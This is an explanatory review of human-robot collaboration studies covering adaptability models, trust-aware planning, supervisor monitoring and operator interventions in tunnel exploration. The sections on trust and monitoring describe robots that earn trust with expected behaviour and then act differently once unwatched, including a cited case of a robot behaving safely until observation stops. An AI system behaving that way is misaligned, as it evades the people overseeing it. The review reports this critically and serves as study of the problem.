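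The robot predicts what its partner will do next using the bounded-memory adaptation model. A "mode" in this model is a plan for how both partners do the task, such as turning the table clockwise together, and is unrelated to the autonomy modes of the slalom course. The person follows one mode and works out the robot's mode from the last k steps, because the model assumes that people in a fast task don't consider everything that has happened so far. If the two modes differ, she switches to the robot's with probability α, called her adaptability, and otherwise keeps her own. α ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches after the first disagreement.

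The chance that she is still insisting after three disagreements is therefore (1 − α)³. This is 0.75³, or about 0.42, for a person with an α of 0.25, and 0.25³, or about 0.016, for a person with an α of 0.75. The first person is 27 times as likely as the second to refuse three times in a row.

The robot doesn't know α when it meets someone new, so it spreads its belief over several possible values. After each disagreement, it multiplies its belief in each value by the probability of what the person just did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If it starts with equal belief in five values, three refusals change its belief like this:

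| Adaptability (α) | Belief at the start | Chance of three refusals | Belief after three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.42 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.13 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 0.02 | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

The average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to about 0.12. Had she switched at the first disagreement, it would have risen to 0.75.

### When the robot should persist

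When carrying the table, the robot has to weigh a better result against the time lost by disagreeing. In one version of the task, the planner assigns 20 points to the better position and 15 to the other, and each step of delay reduces the reward by 10%. If the robot persists for one more step, it has a chance α of getting 18 points (20 × 0.9) and otherwise gives way and gets 13.5 (15 × 0.9). If it gives way at once, it gets 15. Persisting therefore has the higher expected reward only if α is above one third, assuming that both positions take equally long to reach.

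Steering a robot arm by joystick differs from carrying a table because only the robot's motors move the arm. A planner that scored only the result would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a penalty for disagreement in a task with two bottles. The planner gives 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and subtracts up to 0.32 for each step on which the arm seems to be heading for a different bottle from the person's. Persisting toward the better bottle for one more step loses about 0.32 points and has a chance α of gaining one point, so it is worthwhile only when α is above about 0.32, nearly the same threshold as for the table.

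By this rough calculation, a robot that starts with the equal beliefs in the table above should persist once, because its average estimate of α is 0.5. If the person insists, the estimate drops to 0.25 and the robot should give way. The actual planners also consider what the person's next reaction would reveal about her, and the joystick planner must allow for people who overshoot or push the wrong way by mistake. The arm may first move straight ahead, committing to neither bottle while it finds out whether the person follows its lead.

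That caution can work against her. In simulations, even users with an α of 0 sometimes ended up at the robot's bottle. They had pushed straight ahead at first, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, the arm was so close to the robot's goal that the robot carried on.

### Tables on video and bottles on a table

In the first experiment, 69 people did the table task online by choosing actions and watching videos of the results. Some worked with the adaptive robot, which estimated their adaptability. Others worked with a robot that always insisted on the better position, or with one that had learned their preference through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles. People were significantly more likely to change their strategy with the adaptive robot than with the cross-trained one, and they rated its performance no worse. They also found it more trustworthy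 than the robot that always insisted.

The joystick experiment used a real robot arm and had 51 participants. Each participant first said which of two bottles the robot should pick up. The researchers then made the other bottle the better goal, to imitate a situation in which, say, one bottle is too heavy to move second. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots.

With the robot that estimated adaptability, 12 of 16 people went along with its choice of bottle at least once, and nine did so in the last trial. With a robot that simply helped people reach the bottle they wanted, only two of 17 ever changed bottles. The researchers assigned each person to one of the robots and warned both groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, so this is good evidence for the first link, that the robot's persistence changed what people told it to do. Nikolaidis and colleagues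 don't report how often people gave commands, so the experiment doesn't show whether persistence changed that too.

The second link was designed into the robot: repeated contrary commands lowered its estimate of α and so changed its goal. This makes a balancing loop, since disagreement leads one partner or the other to give way, which ends the disagreement. A third robot had no such loop and always went to its own bottle, however often people pushed the joystick.

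Trust in the adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored people but not significantly different from trust in the robot that always obeyed. However, the researchers warned only the people with the adaptive and obedient robots that their robot had "a mind of its own", so some of the distrust in the third group may have come from thinking that the joystick was broken.

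The gain in "performance" also needs careful interpretation. A team scored higher if the arm reached the bottle that the researchers had named as better, so the robot that ignored its human partners got a perfect score by definition. The experiment shows that a robot can persuade people without losing much of their trust, but it doesn't show that anyone cleared a table faster or dropped fewer bottles.

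### A robot that speaks up

In the work described so far, the robot could influence its partner only by moving. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added speech, in an online version of the table task with 151 people. One robot could give a command, "Let's rotate the table clockwise", another could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", and a third stayed silent. The researchers added a second probability to the model, compliance, which is the chance that a person follows a spoken command. They kept it separate from adaptability because people may respond differently to words and to movements.

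| What the robot could say | People who changed strategy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| "I think I know the best way" | 79% |
| A command | 100% |

Commands worked significantly better than either alternative. People trusted the robot that gave commands about as much as the silent one, to within half a point on a five-point scale. Some of the people who changed never heard the robot speak, because they switched after the first disagreement and it didn't need to.

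The difference between 79% and 60% was not significant, and several people doubted the robot's claim. One wrote that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the statement failed to retain trust. Their test failed to show that people trusted this robot as much as the silent one, but it did not show that trust fell. In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers dropped the words "I think" from the statement. This time 90% changed strategy, not significantly more than before, and people still doubted the claim.

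Explanations may still work despite this result, because "I know the best way" gives no reason and people couldn't check it. The researchers cite a 2015 driving study in which performance improved with messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead", which a driver can check by looking through the windscreen. They suggest that HERB could tell people its camera can't see the door, but they didn't test this.

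The perfect score for commands may not carry over to other settings either. The researchers started the table slightly turned towards the worse position to make that position look closer, so people were giving up a preference they had only just formed. The participants were also paid online workers clicking buttons, who had nothing to lose by obeying the robot. Someone carrying a real table, with their own view of the stairs, might object to the robot's command.

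### A fixed share of control

A robot can also share control without estimating anything about the person. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, had 24 people guide a robot arm along a wavy path on a screen. The arm's target position was a weighted average:

target = γ × robot's position + (1 − γ) × person's position

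The person had most of the control when γ was 0.2, and the robot had most of it when γ was 0.8. If the person's hand strayed 5 cm from the path and the robot's position was exactly right, the arm's target would be 4 cm off with γ at 0.2 and 1 cm off with γ at 0.8.

When the robot had the larger share, people rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX and trusted the robot more. The average tracking error fell from 2.2 cm to 0.8 cm. But there was no clear effect on two other measures of workload: how accurately people could tap a rhythm on the keyboard while tracking, and changes in their pupil size. People may have felt less burdened without having much attention to spare. Some said that the robot's help made accurate tracking "more manageable and interesting", so they may have put the effort it saved them back into tracking.

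The errors suggest, though, that people may have steered less carefully when the robot was correcting most of their mistakes. If the robot's own contribution was perfect, an error of 2.2 cm when people had 80% of the control means that their hands were about 2.7 cm off the path, and an error of 0.8 cm when they had 20% means that their hands were about 4.2 cm off. Perhaps they saw the arm close to its target on the screen and so had little to correct. The arm's own imprecision could account for some of the difference between these hand errors, and Pan and colleagues don't report hand positions separately.

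The study also does not show that people trust a robot more just because it has more control. The robot was very accurate, so results were also better when it had a larger share of control, and people trusted it less when the tracking error was larger (r = −0.56). Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the study with a robot that makes mistakes.

This result differs from that of the joystick experiment, where people trusted the robot with complete control the least. In the tracking task, the person and the robot were following the same blue line, whereas the people in the joystick experiment wanted the arm to go to a different bottle from the one the robot was moving it towards. The effect of a robot's share of control on trust probably depends on whether the robot uses it to pursue the person's goal or its own.

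### If the robot is wrong

The robots that estimated adaptability all had a big advantage because the researchers had told them which goal was better. A real robot might be wrong about which bottle is heavier. It would then lead the most adaptable people to the wrong bottle, while stubborn people would not follow it.

The planner could allow for some of this. If the robot is only 80% sure that its bottle is better than the person's, persuading her gains a point 80% of the time and loses a point 20% of the time, an average gain of 0.6. The α threshold for persisting rises from 0.32 to 0.32 / 0.6, or about 0.53, so the robot should no longer persist with someone whose α is 0.5.

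A more basic problem is that the model treats insistence only as a trait of the person, when it may also be evidence about the task. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person knows of a problem the robot can't detect, in which case she never gives in. Otherwise, she insists half the time at each disagreement. After she has insisted three times in a row, the chance that she knows of a problem is 67% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125)). Olsen and Goodrich's users had this kind of knowledge, as they often spotted dead ends before the robot did.

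The robot gives way under either interpretation, so the mistake might not show at first. But if it has attributed the refusals to stubbornness, it still rates its own plan as better and will try it again with the next partner. If it has instead taken them as evidence about the task, it can look for the problem she has seen.

Sometimes it is the person who needs better evidence, and letting her see her own plan fail may help. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a related model in which people can change their view of what works after seeing the results, and a robot may even fail on purpose to teach them. That would be reasonable only when failure does little harm, such as when the robot is handling an empty bottle rather than a full one.

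### If the person changes

The planners treat α as fixed throughout a task. But a tired person may give in just to finish, and the robot would record her as adaptable. Someone who has just watched the robot drop a bottle may refuse to adapt. Robots that plan around a supervisor's trust try to track such changes.

Nikolaidis and colleagues found mixed evidence on how stable adaptability is. In a follow-up with 58 people, those who hadn't adapted with the table were less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a hallway and either they or the robot had to move to the other side. This suggests that α depends partly on the person, not only on the situation. But in the data collected for the talking robot, people with medium or high adaptability became very adaptable after the robot said it knew the best way, while some people with low adaptability did not change.

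The researchers also expected trust to make people more adaptable over time. They reasoned that a robot that gives way would earn the trust of stubborn partners, who would then be more willing to follow it. A repeated table-carrying experiment with 43 people did not support this hypothesis. The effect, if it exists, may take longer than one experiment to appear. People had only three trials with the joystick and two runs with the table in the speech study.

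People could also learn how to handle the robot as they use it for longer. The joystick planner sets k to 1, which means it assumes that people react only to the robot's latest action. That was good enough for three trials, since most of those who changed their minds had just seen the robot move the other way. After a month with the same arm, a person might notice that it always gives way after two firm pushes. She would then push twice every time without looking at where the arm was heading, and would miss any better option it suggested.

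### Later work on co-learning

Researchers now often call this two-way adjustment co-adaptation or co-learning. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and tabulated 77 of them, more than half of them from the last few years of that period. Sixty-nine of the 77 concerned adaptation in both directions. The topics range from rehabilitation devices and brain-computer interfaces to simulated restaurants and search and rescue.

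Some of this work deals with problems that the 2017 experiments left out. In a 2021 study by Hua Zhou and colleagues, with 36 participants, neither the person nor the robot had complete information, so the robot could not simply steer people towards a goal it knew to be better. Emma van Zoelen and colleagues studied patterns of adaptation as they emerged in an earthquake rescue task, instead of representing the person by a single probability. In 2023 her group developed an interface that lets people and AI systems name and discuss those patterns.

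The evidence has grown more slowly than the number of papers. Kumar and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and counted 15 with fewer than ten participants and another 23 that reported none, partly because the review includes concept papers. Its tables list each paper's methods and sample size but not how long people and machines worked together, so readers can't tell from them whether anyone has followed a pair long enough to see adaptability change. One 2013 paper on language lessons with a robot aimed to keep learners engaged over the long term, but the review lists its sample size as one.

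## A robot that plans for its supervisor's trust

The robots in the table and joystick experiments treated a person's adaptability as fixed. Trust changes from one task to the next, so a robot that plans for it must predict how its behaviour will affect the supervisor's trust and how that trust will affect her monitoring. Researchers at Arizona State University studied the link between trust and monitoring in a web experiment and built a planner that relies on that link.

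### Watching the robot or labelling pictures

In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) had people supervise a simulated robot that crossed a map or fetched coffee. Zahedi's doctoral dissertation, *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (2023), gives the details. Sixty-two students did ten rounds each. Before each round, they chose to watch the robot step by step, with a button to stop it, or to label pictures for extra points. After each round, they rated the robot's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. These ratings gave a trust score from 0 to 1.

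People with higher trust scores chose to watch less often, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.21), with trust accounting for about 4% of the variation in their choices. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value (p < 0.0001) suggests. The study collected 558 pairs of trust scores and choices, but the degrees of freedom imply about twice as many, so the analysis seems to have counted each pair twice. The corrected result would still be significant if the pairs were independent, but each person contributed nine of them. If each person counted only once, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.10.

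The researchers also estimated how likely people were to watch at each of four trust levels. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, later fitted the same model to data from their test of the planner:

| Trust score | Chance of watching, 2022 study | Chance of watching, 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 67.3% | 72.1% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 56.5% | 52.3% |
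| 0.75 to 1 | 28.2% | 23.3% |

The 2023 column probably does not independently confirm the 2022 results. The dissertation describes the 2022 study as part of a bigger experiment, and the two used the same tasks.

Most of the drop comes at the highest trust level, and the scoring may partly explain why. A successful round earned 100 points, and labelling pictures instead of watching earned another 100. A failure lost 200 points, unless the participant was watching and stopped the robot, which earned 50. If the robot succeeds with probability p, labelling earns 300p − 100 points on average. Watching earns 50 + 50p, assuming that the watcher stops every run that would fail and no others. Labelling therefore earns more when p is above 60%. If a failure lost 1,000 points, labelling would earn more only when p was above about 90%, and people might well keep watching a robot they trusted quite highly.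 Probabilities learned in this game may therefore not apply to more dangerous work.

### Expected plans and cheap plans

A robot's behaviour is explicable when it matches what the observer expects, but such behaviour can be wasteful. In one of Zahedi and Sreedharan's simulations, a Mars rover can carry several samples at once, but its supervisor believes it must empty its store before collecting another. The rover drops its first sample only because she expects it to.

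The planner scores a plan's explicability by its distance from the plan the supervisor expects. A common measure is how much more effort the plan would take than the expected one, according to her understanding of the task. If her map shows a 13-step route and the robot takes one that looks 19 steps long, the score is −6, while a perfectly explicable plan scores 0.

For each task, the robot can choose the most efficient plan that the supervisor would find fully explicable, the most efficient plan overall, or a compromise between the two. In the planner's model, she is less likely to watch the robot when she trusts it more. If she sees something unexpected, she may stop the robot, and she stops it sooner when her trust is low or the plan is very strange.

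A higher-level decision process then accounts for how each choice affects her trust. An explicable plan raises it by one level, up to the maximum. If the robot follows another plan while she isn't watching, her trust also rises, because she learns only that the robot finished the job. If she is watching, her trust stays the same or falls by one level, and it is more likely to fall the stranger the plan looks. This creates a reinforcing loop in the model, because success she doesn't watch raises her trust, which makes her less likely to watch next time.

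### Choosing a route

Suppose the familiar route carries a penalty of 20 and a shorter, unfamiliar one carries a penalty of 12, but being stopped adds another 30. If there is a 90% chance that the supervisor will watch and stop the robot on the shorter route, that route has an expected penalty of 12 + 0.9 × 30 = 39, so the robot should take the familiar one. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty falls to 12 + 0.2 × 30 = 18, so the shorter route is better.

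The two routes cost the same when the chance is about 27%. Assuming that everyone who watches also stops the robot, this lies between the table's two estimates for the highest trust level, 23.3% and 28.2%. The shorter route costs about 19 at the lower estimate and about 20.5 at the higher one, so a small difference in the estimate can change the robot's choice.

The full model also counts future trust. At the highest trust level and a 25% chance of being stopped, the shorter route costs 19.5 on average, which saves 0.5. But one time in four the supervisor sees the robot do something unexpected and may trust it less afterwards. If that loss of trust adds more than 2 to the cost of later tasks, the familiar route is better. At low trust, the extra 8 for the familiar route goes partly toward building trust, which will let the robot take lower-cost routes later.

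For most of the settings that Zahedi and Sreedharan tried on the office maps, the best policy was to follow the plan the supervisor expected at the two lower trust levels and the lowest-cost plan at the two higher ones. In the rover simulation, the best policy followed the expected plan at every level except the highest. Starting from the lowest trust level, this policy had an expected total cost of about 179, compared with 416 for always following the expected plan.

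### Four robots and one very expensive route

In the experiment with people, 79 participants, nearly all students, chose between watching and labelling, as in the web study. Each participant's trust score determined the robot's next task. The map on the screen was wrong in every task, so the robot's best route looked impossible or unnecessarily long.

| Trust score | Task | Cost of expected route | Cost of cheapest route |
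|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Reach a marked point | 8 | 6 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Bring coffee to a room | 12 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Bring coffee, on another map | 17 | 8 |
| 0.75 to 1 | Move coffee between rooms | 500 | 19 |

One robot followed the trust-aware policy, taking the expected route in the first two tasks and the most efficient route in the remaining tasks. The second always took the expected route and the third always the most efficient one. The fourth chose between these two routes at random, and none of the four used the compromise plan.

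Team cost was the cost of the robot's routes plus the minutes people spent watching it. It averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the one that always took the expected route. Most of the twentyfold difference must come from the last task, where the expected route cost 500. People probably spent about six of their ten rounds on that task, given the average of 3,170. If the expected route in the last task had cost twice as much as the cheapest one, as it did in the second task, the average would have been about 300. The trust-aware robot's team cost would still have been about half that, which is a more reasonable estimate of what the method could save in ordinary work.

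The printed standard deviation of 4,045 for the robot that always took the expected route can't be right either, because ten rounds at about 500 each can't produce that much variation around the average. Zahedi and Sreedharan also don't report a significance test of team cost against the robot that always took the cheapest route. That robot's routes would have cost at most 190 over ten rounds, so its main disadvantage would have been the tasks left unfinished when people stopped it.

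In the last round, trust averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the most efficient route. The trust-aware robot's lead over both was statistically significant. Trust rose even faster with the robot that always took the expected route, but the difference between it and the trust-aware robot was not statistically significant.

Zahedi and Sreedharan left out everyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer. Judging by the reported statistics, this removed 27 of the 79 people, including eight of the 18 who had the robot that always took the expected route. People who quickly came to trust a robot would be especially likely to stop watching and be left out, so the results may understate how much explicable behaviour increases trust. The results are also better evidence about trust than about the first link, because the paper reports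 how much people watched only as part of the team cost.

### If the robot's map is wrong

The planner assumes that the robot's model of the task is correct. Under that assumption, monitoring has no benefit and can only lead to needless stops, so the ideal supervisor would never watch the robot. The assumption was harmless in the experiment because the researchers had given the robot the correct map. But if a real robot's map shows an open door where there is now a wall, an interruption may save the task.

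Even a small chance of error can change the best choice. With a 20% chance of being stopped, the shorter route has an expected cost of 18. If the robot's map is wrong and nobody is watching, the robot fails, at an assumed cost of 200. The robot is unsupervised 80% of the time, so a 1.25% chance of a wrong map adds 0.8 × 0.0125 × 200 = 2 to the expected cost, which cancels the shorter route's advantage over the familiar one.

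Zahedi and Sreedharan recognise this problem. They suggest, but didn't test, giving the robot some uncertainty about its own model and a large penalty for failing unobserved, so that it doesn't encourage its supervisor to trust it completely when this isn't warranted. This would help only if the robot had a good estimate of how often its model was wrong.

The planner's assumptions about people may also be too simple. In the version used for the experiment, a supervisor who watches the robot take its most efficient route always loses trust. In a later study that Zahedi describes, 21 people watched a video of a robot that was supposed to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. It ignored a purple block within easy reach and moved two red blocks to get to another purple one. Trust rose anyway, perhaps because people had previously seen only a picture of the robot and now saw it finish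 the job. A supervisor who lets an odd plan run to the end may come to trust the robot more.

### Estimating trust from what people do

In Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment, people told the robot how much they trusted it by answering four questions after every round. Few supervisors would be willing to do this all day. Chen (2018) instead treats trust as a hidden variable that the robot must estimate. The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when some relevant facts are hidden, with models of trust and human decisions learned from data.

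*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) applies this method to clearing a table. The robot moved plastic bottles first to build trust, and moved a wine glass only when its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. A robot that ignored trust began with the glass, and a person with low initial trust intervened.

A supervisor's monitoring is only a rough indication of her trust. Suppose the robot starts by treating all four trust levels as equally likely, uses the 2023 probabilities, and she doesn't watch for three tasks in a row. If her trust has not changed, the probability the robot assigns to the highest level rises from 25% to about 72%. Averaged over all four levels, the chance that she will watch the next task is still about 33%, which is too high for the robot to take the shorter route in the earlier example. She may also have been too busy to look, in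 which case 72% is too high an estimate.

### Why more trust can be the wrong goal

The gaze studies found that people also look less at automation that has proved reliable, which can be sensible. But the planner rewards the robot for raising trust whether or not the robot deserves it. Zahedi formally defines trust as appropriate when the probability of success that the person expects equals the robot's actual probability of success. If a robot succeeds 70% of the time and its supervisor expects 90%, her trust should fall to be better calibrated, but a planner designed to reduce interruptions is not rewarded for lowering it.

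The trust-aware policy also has the robot earn trust by following familiar routes, then take unfamiliar ones once the supervisor has stopped watching. She learns little from the familiar routes about how well it handles the others. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (2019) describes a more worrying version, in which a robot behaves safely until people stop observing it, then breaks their trust when the stakes are high. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), which models trust as reduced monitoring between agents that interact repeatedly, finds that trust can evolve despite this risk, although trusting agents still make the effort to check occasionally.

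Advising the supervisor how much to watch may be safer than having the robot manage her trust. The 2019 study calculates a "trust boundary", the least monitoring that makes sticking to a safe plan worthwhile for the robot. Some people have trouble finding this limit. Zahedi reports that 15 participants in one experiment found good strategies but then watched less, which let the robot take the riskier plan.

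In a follow-up with 26 students, the recommended monitoring limit was 10 of the 29 steps in the safe plan. Half the students were told the limit and stayed close to it. The other students' monitoring still differed significantly from it in the final round. The limit was fixed for a robot whose incentives the researchers knew, and a real supervisor would need a different one whenever those incentives changed.

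### Giving a reason instead of taking the long way

A robot can also change what the supervisor expects. If the rover tells her that it can carry several samples, it no longer has to empty its store to look sensible. Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner therefore counts a low-cost plan as explicable if the robot explains it well enough, and adds the cost of communicating to the cost of the plan. In the route example, an explanation that costs 5 would raise the shorter route's total from 12 to 17, still below the familiar route's 20. If the supervisor remembered the explanation, later trips by the shorter route would cost only 12. The planner leaves out this saving because it treats each task as independent. The experiment didn't test explanations.

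Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, did test one. In a virtual military mission, 82 people followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. The robot had crossed a bridge in training, but during the mission it left the planned route and headed for the riverbed. It did so silently for half the participants, while the others heard regular updates and a reason for the change: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up."

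Trust fell when the robot took a detour without explanation but held steady when it gave its reason, leaving the two groups 1.2 points apart on a seven-point scale. The explanation didn't increase reported workload. The robot had also given one group updates during training, when trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the stated reason probably mattered more than communication in general. The study can't show whether explanations reduce monitoring or interventions, because participants had to stay close to the robot and couldn't change its route.

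For half of each group, the reason for the detour turned out to be wrong, and the mission failed because the riverbed hadn't fully dried and quicksand blocked the way. Failure lowered trust, but the explanation's benefit did not differ significantly between successful and failed missions. People who had heard a wrong reason and whose mission failed did not trust the robot significantly less than people who had heard no reason and whose mission succeeded. An explanation can therefore protect trust that a robot hasn't earned. The river was out of sight when the robot turned, so nobody could check its claim. A photograph of the riverbed would have let people judge the new route.

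## Tunnel-exploring robots: when operators step in and when robots ask

The robot that turned towards the riverbed gave its reasons to people who couldn't change its route. Operators of search robots can usually intervene, so when a robot does something puzzling, they have to decide whether to interrupt it. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University examined that decision in three studies of one robot system. Its robots navigate unfamiliar places on their own, which most of the machines in the earlier experiments could not do.

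CSIRO's team built the system for the Subterranean Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Robots searched tunnels, caves and underground buildings for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) explains that the robots had to be able to work on their own because underground conditions severely limit communications. The robots share their maps and bid against one another for tasks. An operator can drive a robot by joystick, give it waypoints, or mark part of the map as a priority and let the robots work out which of them should go. The team tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-break.

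### Twelve missions with and without an operator

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) analysed 16 real missions, but only 12 of them provide a comparison between human-robot teams and fully autonomous robots. The other four were hour-long cave runs that all had an operator, who drove robots manually for 3.6% of the time.

The 12 half-hour missions, held at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, form six pairs. In the first mission of each pair, one of two expert operators directed three or four ground robots. In the second, the same number of robots searched the same course while the same operator watched. He could check their pictures of possible objects and submit reports, but he couldn't steer them. Each course held 16 objects, and a correct report within five metres of the object scored a point.

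| Pair | Objects found with operator steering | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| First course, operator A | 15 | 15 |
| First course, operator B | 16 | 13 |
| Second course, operator A | 14 | 7 |
| Second course, operator B | 14 | 14 |
| Third course, operator A | 15 | 14 |
| Third course, operator B | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81. That figure seems to include two objects reported after time ran out, though they say they didn't score those objects.

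Most of the difference comes from a single pair. On the second course, a narrow gap kept the robots from reaching much of the site, and they found nothing new between minutes 13 and 25. One robot got through but stopped exploring because its software had generated no task on the far side. The operator, who could only watch, thought that "a couple of waypoints probably would have done the trick". This is the study's clearest case of a small intervention that would have helped a great deal.

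Yet when robots searched the same course alone while the other operator watched, the robots found 14 objects, as many as either operator's team. So the robots needed help there only some of the time, and one run can't show whether that was usual. Six pairs are also too few to show whether operators help in general. Only three pairs differed, and if a coin toss had decided each of them, the same side would have won all three a quarter of the time.

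The teams with an operator also covered about 11% more ground than the robots alone. They had two safety incidents and the robots alone had three, but these numbers are far too small to compare.

### What the operators gave up by steering

Operators in the MIT experiment spent most of each trial driving robots by hand, while operators in Brisbane drove for about two minutes per mission. The Brisbane operators still had plenty of influence, because the robots spent 70% of the mission time following their tasks and priorities and only 12% in full autonomy. One mark on the map can direct a robot for several minutes, so time at the joystick is a poor measure of how much control an operator has. Robinson and colleagues don't report how many commands the operators gave.

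Steering took operators' attention away from what the robots had found. After a robot detected an object, operators who were also steering took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at the report, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they weren't. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds when they weren't steering.

In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't open the report until ten minutes later and submitted it at 13 minutes 50 seconds. In the paired mission without steering, the robots took more than three and a half minutes longer to find the mannequin, but the operator reported it six minutes sooner, which would have been better for a real casualty.

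This comparison is a little unfair to the steering operators. Nobody had told them to report quickly, and by the second mission they had already seen that day's objects. In the autonomous missions they also had less to do with each report, because the rules stopped them from correcting a wrong label or position. But they rated the missions with steering as more mentally and physically demanding, with more time pressure and effort, so divided attention probably explains some of the delay.

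Intervention could also damage the robots. One operator recalled an earlier cave run, outside the experiment, when he and a colleague took over because they lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy, and the robots rolled over and broke. After watching the robots deal with an awkward door by themselves, he said he would probably have done more damage by taking over.

Operators' worries were sometimes justified. During an autonomous mission, one operator saw a four-legged Spot robot walk into long grass, where he would have taken control and moved it away, and the robot fell. In another case, an operator expected the robots to run out of time on a route they had chosen, but they covered it quickly. Even people with experience of about 100 missions could not reliably tell from the control room which odd decisions would end badly.

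Operators also intervened for reasons other than what the robots were doing at the time. One said earlier trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood, which made him want to step in more often. Another took the joystick late in a mission because he knew there were objects left to find. An experimenter who only counted interventions might read both as signs of distrust.

After the autonomous missions, the operators said that they trusted the robots more and would be less likely to intervene. Because they hadn't been allowed to steer, they had seen what the robots could do alone. One suggested that new operators start this way. The idea is sensible and might weaken the loop of distrust and disuse that Lee and See described. However, the evidence comes from interviews with two operators, and the study didn't test whether they later intervened less.

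However much operators trusted the robots, they might not know that a robot's motor had failed until they happened to check that robot and saw that it hadn't moved. One operator asked for "more of an alert system".

### Novices step in sooner

Both Brisbane operators were experts. For *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2025), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO and Monash: 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics and five experienced users. Each supervised one tracked robot as it explored four simulated tunnels. The simulation used the same navigation software and kind of operator display as the real system.

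The researchers recorded the robot's runs in advance, so every participant saw the same behaviour. In each tunnel the robot hesitated or turned back at several places before it reached a planned failure, such as getting stuck at a dead end. Participants could intervene once, by placing a waypoint, which ended the run. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from that moment to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

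Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They responded to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot stopping or returning to areas it had already explored. The others tended to wait until closer to the planned failure. One participant with intermediate experience gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time".

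Such patience is worth learning only if the robot often recovers by itself, which a novice has no way of knowing. Suppose a robot stalls ten times and recovers by itself within 15 seconds on six of those occasions, and each intervention takes 20 seconds. An operator who always steps in at once spends 200 seconds on the stalls. If she waits 15 seconds first, she handles only four and spends 80 seconds. She gains two minutes for her other robots, and the robot stands still for at most 30 seconds longer in total. If only one stall in ten cleared by itself, waiting would save her just 20 seconds and keep the robot still for up to 130 seconds longer.

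Experienced users also directed the robot away from the place where it would fail. Most people in every group put the waypoint close to the robot, but novices and intermediate users often put it in the wrong direction. In one tunnel, they sent the robot into the narrow passage where it would get stuck.

The robot covered significantly more ground after help from experienced or intermediate users than after help from novices. Novices' help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone, and some of their interventions reduced the area it covered. So their early commands don't look like the foresight that Olsen and Goodrich noticed in people who spotted dead ends before the robot did. We can't tell how much of the shortfall came from acting too soon and how much from choosing poor waypoints. The researchers could find out by rerunning the simulation with a novice's waypoint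 sent when an experienced user stepped in, and an experienced user's waypoint sent when a novice stepped in.

In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until close to the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Each person could intervene only once, so anyone who had stepped in earlier could not correct it.

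### How firm is the difference?

The experienced group had only five people, and the statistics probably make the results look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues report 96 error degrees of freedom, which is 108 observations (27 people in four tunnels) minus one for each of the 12 combinations of tunnel and expertise group. This would be right if the observations came from 108 different people, but an impatient person is likely to intervene early in all four tunnels. A test of expertise should therefore depend on how much the 27 people differ from one another, which, with three expertise groups, leaves 27 − 3 = 24 degrees of freedom.

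How much this matters depends on how consistent people were. Let ρ be the correlation between the same person's timings in different tunnels. The reported F statistic for timing, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, was 5.35. A test that allowed for the repeated measurements would give roughly

F = 5.35 / (1 + 3ρ)

With 24 degrees of freedom, F must exceed 3.40 for significance at the 5% level. The difference in timing is significant only if ρ is below about 0.19. People who are patient in one tunnel are probably patient in the next, so ρ could easily be higher. The reported F for the waypoint's position was 3.40, which is borderline even if ρ is zero.

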